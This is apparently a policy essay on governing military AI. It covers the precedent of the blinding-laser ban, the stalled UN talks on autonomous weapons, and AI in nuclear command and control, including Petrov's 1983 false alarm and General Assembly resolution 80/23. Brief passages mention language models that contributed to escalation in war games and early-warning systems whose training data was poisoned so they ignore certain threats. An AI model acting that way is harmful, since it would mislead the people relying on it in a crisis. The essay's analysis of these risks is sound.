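*The time to negotiate rules for AI in nuclear weapons is now*, an article from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, calls the American proposal of 1946 noble and argues that negotiators should begin at once because stability can take decades to achieve. But the diplomats of 1946 did start early, and they failed because each of the two strongest powers thought it would be safer with the bomb than with a treaty the other might break. If that is right, an early start achieves little unless the countries able to build a weapon can do without it. Nakamitsu's remarks at Columbia about political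 will fit the events of 1946 better than the idea that nuclear rules came too late.

One nuclear rule, the 1967 Outer Space Treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, did come in time. States agreed to it before any of them had stationed one there.

### A weapon banned before it spread

Blinding lasers are a better precedent for an early ban. In October 1995, the CCW's members adopted a protocol against lasers designed to blind people permanently. Prototypes existed, and a Chinese manufacturer had shown one at arms fairs, but no army had used them widely. The protocol took effect in 1998, and Russia and the United States joined it. In Nagasaki, Nakamitsu listed this ban among the successes of humanitarian disarmament, though she drew no lesson from its timing.

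She also cited the 1868 St Petersburg conference, where states renounced exploding bullets because they caused unnecessary suffering. Russia had developed such a bullet and called the conference to ban it.

The laser protocol is also encouraging because it bans only one use of lasers. Soldiers still use them to measure distances and guide bombs. A treaty could treat AI the same way.

Blinding lasers were easy to give up, though, because they had one narrow use that armies could manage without. Autonomy is useful in far more situations. For instance, a drone that can find its target by itself may still complete an attack after jamming cuts the radio link to its pilot. The CCW takes decisions by consensus, so any member can block them. The protocol probably succeeded in 1995 because no government wanted blinding lasers badly enough to block it.

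### Where AI differs from the bomb

Paul Scharre, an American analyst of military AI, discussed the limits of such comparisons on a Carnegie Council podcast that included cautions about applying ideas like the arms race and deterrence to AI. Several of the differences concern what an inspector or customs officer could check.

Nuclear weapons need rare materials. Hirata (2021), in *第２の軍事革命* ("The second military revolution"), compares what one person would need to build a nuclear weapon and an AI weapon from scratch. The person would need official permission even to possess the nuclear materials, the authorities limit the quantities, and doing it in secret is a crime. Shops and mail-order firms sell the parts for the AI weapon, and open-source sites supply the code. Hirata puts the AI weapon's cost between a few thousand and several hundred thousand yen, or a few thousand dollars at most.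 Governments therefore cannot control AI weapons by restricting materials, as they do with nuclear weapons. The largest AI models do need scarce chips, but software that recognises a truck does not.

This makes it much easier for armed groups to get such weapons. Noah Sylvia of the British think tank RUSI is certain they will acquire military AI, because so much of it builds on open-source technology, according to RUSI's *AI and the Military*. Nakamitsu told Envoy Magazine that this is African states' main worry, and that diplomats were saying little about what happens when autonomous weapons become cheap.

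A treaty between states does not bind rebels or terrorists. Yukie Osa of Rikkyo University raised this problem at the Hiroshima panel in connection with landmines. According to UNITAR, she described Geneva Call, which asks armed groups to sign their own commitment. A treaty could also stop governments from supplying such groups. Someone can build a single drone in a garage, but supplying thousands of reliable ones takes factories and exporters, which governments can regulate.

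AI also has many civilian uses, and Nakamitsu calls it "an enabling technology – like electricity". Global Issues' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026) notes that chips designed for civilian products are already moving to the battlefield. The laser protocol suggests that rules can cover the weapon without restricting the technology behind it.

Verification is harder, because an inspector cannot tell by looking at a drone whether it waits for a pilot's command, as they could count missiles, and a software update could change that overnight. Nakamitsu hopes that AI will help to check arms agreements, for example by analysing satellite images, though this would help with bases and launchers rather than code. Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, said in ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) that it is also hard to say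 at what point people lose control, because AI is entering so many military tasks, from early warning to reconnaissance.

Supporters of a treaty can reply that the laser protocol has no inspectors either. States would have to rely on test records, wreckage and investigations after attacks. This is a fair reply, but compliance would still depend largely on the goodwill of governments, and some may cheat.

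### How late is it already?

In 1946 one country had the bomb and had used it twice. Many countries now use military AI. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, drones able to strike targets independently have appeared in a few cases but not yet on a wide scale. The UN News report that Global Issues carried in July 2026 described "killer robots" as already the norm on the battlefield, which is probably an exaggeration. Activists have every reason to stress the danger, so their more modest account is more believable.

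Nakamitsu's examples from 2024 were mostly about military AI in the wider sense. She mentioned drones in Ukraine, as well as Lavender, reportedly an AI system for locating Hamas operatives in Gaza. A system that finds people for soldiers to attack does not attack anyone by itself. The opportunity she saw in 2018 has therefore shrunk but not disappeared.

States have also banned weapons after using them on a huge scale. They outlawed the use of poison gas in 1925, years after the First World War, and Nakamitsu said in Nagasaki that this norm prepared the way for the elimination of chemical weapons. This helps the case for a treaty but weakens the case for urgency, because a late rule can still work. Early rules then matter mainly because people would die in the meantime, and because armies find it harder to give up weapons they have learned to depend on.

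### The missed target of 2026

Guterres had asked states to agree by 2026 on a binding treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulate all others. When Envoy asked whether the treaty might miss that date, Nakamitsu said it would "probably not" be ready, because the CCW's experts had no mandate to negotiate one. ABC News later described 2026 as the deadline only for starting negotiations, and states missed that deadline too.

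The main opponents are Russia and the United States, which want more freedom to develop these weapons, ABC News reports. Both governments have long argued that existing humanitarian law already applies to autonomous weapons. They are right, and Nakamitsu agrees, but she sees "gray zones". For example, the law requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, but it does not settle how much control a person must have over a drone that makes this distinction. The United States has also promoted a voluntary declaration on military AI, which 56 countries had endorsed by the time of the Envoy interview. Nakamitsu called such efforts outside the UN "quite helpful".

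The CCW's expert group adopted a report in September 2026. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, considers it heavily watered down. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, so his judgement is partisan, but his account of the November review conference is detailed. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed negotiations. A clear majority supported a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states wanted it within a year.

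Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Thursday evening, square brackets, which mark disputed wording, surrounded all the important parts of the proposal. On the last night the majority gave up one phrase after another to win over Russia and the United States. At about two in the morning the draft still contained the verb "negotiate" and the words "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by half past three neither was in the draft. On 21 November states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition, and notes that the agreement does not settle whether any future measures will be binding.

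Nakamitsu hailed a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass could be seen as half full or half empty. Half empty seems closer, because although states now have a date and a task, any one of the CCW's 128 members can still block a binding text, as Russia has just shown it is willing to do. Three days later Guterres repeated to the Security Council his call for urgent negotiations on a binding treaty, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Russia and the United States do take part in looser arrangements. Geiss said that they and the other three recognised nuclear powers have all helped to fund UNIDIR's new centre on AI, which is drafting voluntary guidelines for industry.

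Løvold concludes that governments serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the CCW. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster munitions left the same forum and wrote their treaties without the largest military powers, and the TPNW's supporters went ahead without any nuclear-armed state. Osa told the Hiroshima audience that the 1997 mine ban had created a global norm, but that fighters were laying mines again in Syria and others were using them against Rohingya refugees in Myanmar.

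## AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons

Nuclear history can support the case for rules on autonomous weapons only by analogy, but it applies directly to AI in nuclear command and control, which involves the kind of weapon that destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. If faulty software helped to start a nuclear war, people would die from the blast, fire and radiation that survivors have described. The question is whether AI makes such a war more likely.

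Nuclear command and control is the people, sensors, communications and procedures a government uses to order a nuclear launch or hold it back. Governments reveal little about how their systems work. In *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a report from the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) name three main areas where states use or might use AI: warning of attacks, finding targets, and advising decision-makers. While an autonomous drone can kill somebody whom no person chose to attack, a person would almost certainly still give the order in a nuclear crisis, but AI might have shaped everything that person believed about the situation.

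### From sensor to launch

Suppose a satellite detects a hot flare over a missile field. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and one from a nearby submarine takes much less, so every later step has to fit into that time. AI could help tell a missile's exhaust from sunlight, a fire or a space launch. It could also confuse them and raise a false alarm, or miss a real attack. Su and colleagues note that fear of missing an attack may push states to automate more.

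Officers then compare the satellite's warning with radar and intelligence. AI could combine these sources much faster than people, but developers have little data to train it on because there have been so few nuclear crises. Su and colleagues write that this shortage leads to reliance on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and that several studies and war games found such models could contribute to escalation. An enemy might also tamper with the training data. *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, from the Singapore research school RSIS, gives the example of a system that has learned to ignore certain threats, a flaw that might stay hidden until a crisis.

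Next, advisers tell the leader what seems to be happening and what the options are. Kimball (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, worries that software will leave out the more creative options. For example, it might list possible strikes but not a telephone call to the other side. Leaders under stress are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's analysis over one's own judgement.

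Finally, the leader gives an order, and crews check that it is genuine and launch. Governments that have spoken publicly about AI want people to keep making this decision. But automation at this stage dates back at least to the 1980s, when the Soviet Union built Perimeter, a partly automatic system for passing on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership.

Sometimes there is hardly any time for these steps. During the fighting of May 2025, India fired BrahMos cruise missiles with AI-based guidance at Pakistan, and one target was an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su and colleagues report that an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister said the country had only 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether the incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. They think this gives Pakistan a strong incentive to use more AI. The episode suggests a conventional weapon can put pressure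 on the people making nuclear decisions even if neither country uses AI in its nuclear command.

### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet Union's new satellite early-warning system. Its computers reported one American missile launch, then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Relations between the two countries were already very tense because a Soviet fighter had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, killing all 269 people on board.

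Petrov's job was to assess the warning and report to his superiors, who would have had only minutes to advise the leadership. He could not launch anything himself. He told them it was a false alarm because he thought the United States would hardly start a nuclear war with five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new and imperfect, and the ground radars showed nothing. He later admitted he had not been sure. Investigators found that the satellite system had registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as missile exhaust.

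The error therefore passed through the sensors and warning software before a person stopped it at the assessment stage. Su and colleagues cite the incident as an example of the danger of immature or poorly tested systems. Oko was only partly automated and did not use AI in the modern sense, so the case is weak evidence of how often today's software would fail.

Petrov's case suggests what a person needs to be useful when a machine raises an alarm. He had a separate source of evidence, some knowledge of the machine's weaknesses, and permission to disagree with it. An officer without these would probably have passed the alarm on. Even with them, a more obedient officer might have done the same, so one good guess doesn't prove that people are reliable.

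### Could AI give leaders more time?

The 1983 alarm can also be used to argue for AI. Better software might have recognised the reflection, or checked the satellite data against other sources within seconds. Su and colleagues accept that AI could process warning data much faster, potentially giving decision-makers more time to respond. An extra five minutes could be enough to wait for radar data.

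Better software could make warnings of a nuclear attack much more reliable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an attack on any given day is one in a million. The warning system never misses an attack, but it raises a false alarm once in 10,000 days, or about every 27 years. Over a million days there would be about one real attack and 100 false alarms, so an alarm would have only about a 1% chance of being real. If AI made false alarms a hundred times rarer, that chance would rise to about 50%. But nobody could confirm the improvement by experience, because false alarms would then come about once in a million days, which is more than 2,700 years.

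The result also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If leaders believe war is close and put the chance of an attack that day at one in a thousand, an alarm from the original system seems about 91% likely to be real. Because no satellite can measure that starting figure, it depends on a political judgement about the adversary, like Petrov's judgement that nobody would attack with only five missiles.

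Leaders may not get the extra minutes either, because a military that gets its assessment sooner can plan to fire sooner instead of using the time to deliberate. The United States keeps the option of launching its land-based missiles before an incoming attack lands. AI may make it easier to find submarines and mobile launchers. Su and colleagues warn that a country afraid of losing its weapons this way might also prepare to launch on warning, though they write that AI has not yet been directly associated with such preparations.

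As with autonomous weapons, merely approving a machine's assessment may not amount to control. A president with four minutes left to decide, for example, might face a screen that puts the probability of an attack at 98%. She would have the legal authority to refuse but no basis for doing so. Su and colleagues also fear that operators will gradually mistake the software's suggestions for their own judgement. AI is therefore easier to defend as an additional check that officers can question than as a replacement for existing checks.

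### Two speeches in autumn 2025

Nakamitsu spoke about nuclear weapons and new technology when she opened the first UN Youth4Disarmament Forum in New York on 16 October 2025. In *Remarks at the United Nations Youth4Disarmament Forum* (2025), she said technological change was often outpacing efforts to manage it, but she did not mention Hiroshima, Nagasaki or AI by name. She asked for young people to help set the agenda in disarmament talks at every level, for more mentoring and fellowships to prepare them, and for the forum to meet regularly, ideally every other year.

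She was much more specific in *The Disarmament Agenda: 80 Years After Hiroshima* (2025), a keynote speech she gave to an EU conference on disarmament in Brussels on 11 November. She began with the two bombings, which she said belonged to the moment when humanity first had the means to annihilate itself, and added that eighty years later "we continue to roll the dice with these cataclysmic weapons". In the next sentence she listed emerging technologies among the features of a more dangerous world, which is the closest she came to connecting the bombings with AI.

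Nakamitsu turned to AI later, under the third of five challenges, and did not refer back to Hiroshima. She said that AI in nuclear command and control "compresses decision-making timelines", which increases the risk of escalation and potentially catastrophe. She also warned that hacking or false signals aimed at nuclear systems could lead to an unintended launch. She said, citing Guterres, that all nuclear-armed states must agree to keep decisions on nuclear weapons "in human hands, not machines".

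A listener can easily conclude from the two passages that the kind of weapon that destroyed Hiroshima still exists and that AI could make its use more likely. Nakamitsu does not put it that way, so this link is an inference, but a much smaller one than linking Hiroshima to autonomous drones.

She also urged states to explore ways to build confidence that account for new technologies. Her Cold War examples included advance notice of missile launches and military exercises, agreements on incidents at sea, and reliable communication in a crisis. She suggested rethinking arms control now, so that ideas would be ready when relations improved. She did not ask states to keep AI out of nuclear command altogether or say which steps before the final decision people must control.

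### The General Assembly's demand

Mexico had already proposed a resolution on the subject with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta, and ten more countries co-sponsored it, according to the United Nations voting record. In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) describes it as the General Assembly's first attempt to address the risks of AI in nuclear command. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved the resolution on 31 October 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December by 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

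In resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It urged nuclear-weapon states to publish policies affirming that systems with AI will not initiate decisions to use nuclear weapons on their own. The resolution is not legally binding. Mexico's delegate stressed that it created no new process and had no budgetary cost, according to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025).

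No nuclear-armed state voted for even this resolution. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea opposed it, as did Argentina, Burundi and, in the final vote, the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained. In the committee vote, Japan and every NATO member without its own nuclear weapons also abstained. Australia voted in favour even though it too relies on American nuclear protection.

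A paragraph on AI's technical limits won the least support in the committee, with 94 votes in favour, 8 against and 47 abstentions. The sponsors warned in it that malfunctions, intrusions and biases could produce convincing but false outputs ("hallucinations") and lead to accidental or unauthorised nuclear use.

Britain, France and the United States voted against the resolution, jointly objecting in France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) that it said too little about AI's potential benefits. They have a point, since the sponsors mentioned AI's uses in disarmament and risk reduction but not in early warning. Australia also wanted more on the opportunities, but did not consider this a reason to vote no. A demand for human control is compatible with using AI, and the three governments repeated their commitment to human control in the same statement.

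Russia's delegate called the resolution premature because states had not agreed on what "AI" or "human control" means. He wanted talks on the subject to take place mainly among states with nuclear weapons, as part of wider discussions on strategic stability. According to RSIS, Pakistan objected that the text missed nuclear risks from AI outside command systems and ignored differences in how nuclear-armed states run those systems and disclose information about them. Russia is right that agreed definitions are missing, but their absence is a good reason for more discussion. Russia, the United States, Britain and France all voted against the paragraph that put the subject on the Assembly's 2026 agenda.

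### Promises to keep people in charge

Several of these governments had already promised human control. Britain, France and the United States did so in a joint paper for the 2022 NPT review conference. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Britain, France, Pakistan and the United States endorsed a 2024 summit document that calls for human control and involvement in nuclear decisions. Su and colleagues cite studies on Russia that found broad support for the principle among experts, and they describe an unofficial debate in India.

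The promises differ in scope. The American and Chinese wording covers only the decision to use the weapons, so a government could let AI run the warning and assessment stages and still comply. The British, French and American promise extends to "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions". This should include at least some of the warning stage, but each government decides which actions are critical. Su and colleagues find broad agreement that people must stay in control, but not on which actions they must control. They also warn that states could change their positions to gain a military advantage.

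The 2026 NPT review conference was a chance to settle some of these questions. The Stockholm Initiative, a group of states without nuclear weapons, had submitted a paper on emerging technologies for it. In Brussels, Nakamitsu had called for flexibility and warned that a third failure in a row would threaten "the regime's very credibility". The conference failed, so its members made no collective commitment on AI in nuclear command.

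Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association in Washington, considers human control necessary but insufficient without shared definitions and a way to hold governments accountable. He wants the major nuclear-armed states to make a formal commitment, ideally a binding one, and to discuss automatic "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. He also wants their militaries to report regularly on the AI they use in nuclear operations, with independent audits, and to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, a change that would give leaders more time whatever software they use. But he writes that the Trump administration has not engaged constructively with Russia or China on nuclear weapons since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. This lack of engagement weakens Russia's case for leaving the subject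 mainly to the nuclear-armed states.

Geiss of UNIDIR also expressed concern, telling reporters on 20 October 2026 that "the margin for human judgment is increasingly narrow", including in nuclear matters, ABC News reports. His institute planned to launch a forum on military AI two days later for governments, companies and researchers, though he was vague about what it would do. He saw some willingness to act among the major powers and mentioned a September proposal for the United States and China to alert each other to AI problems that could threaten national security.
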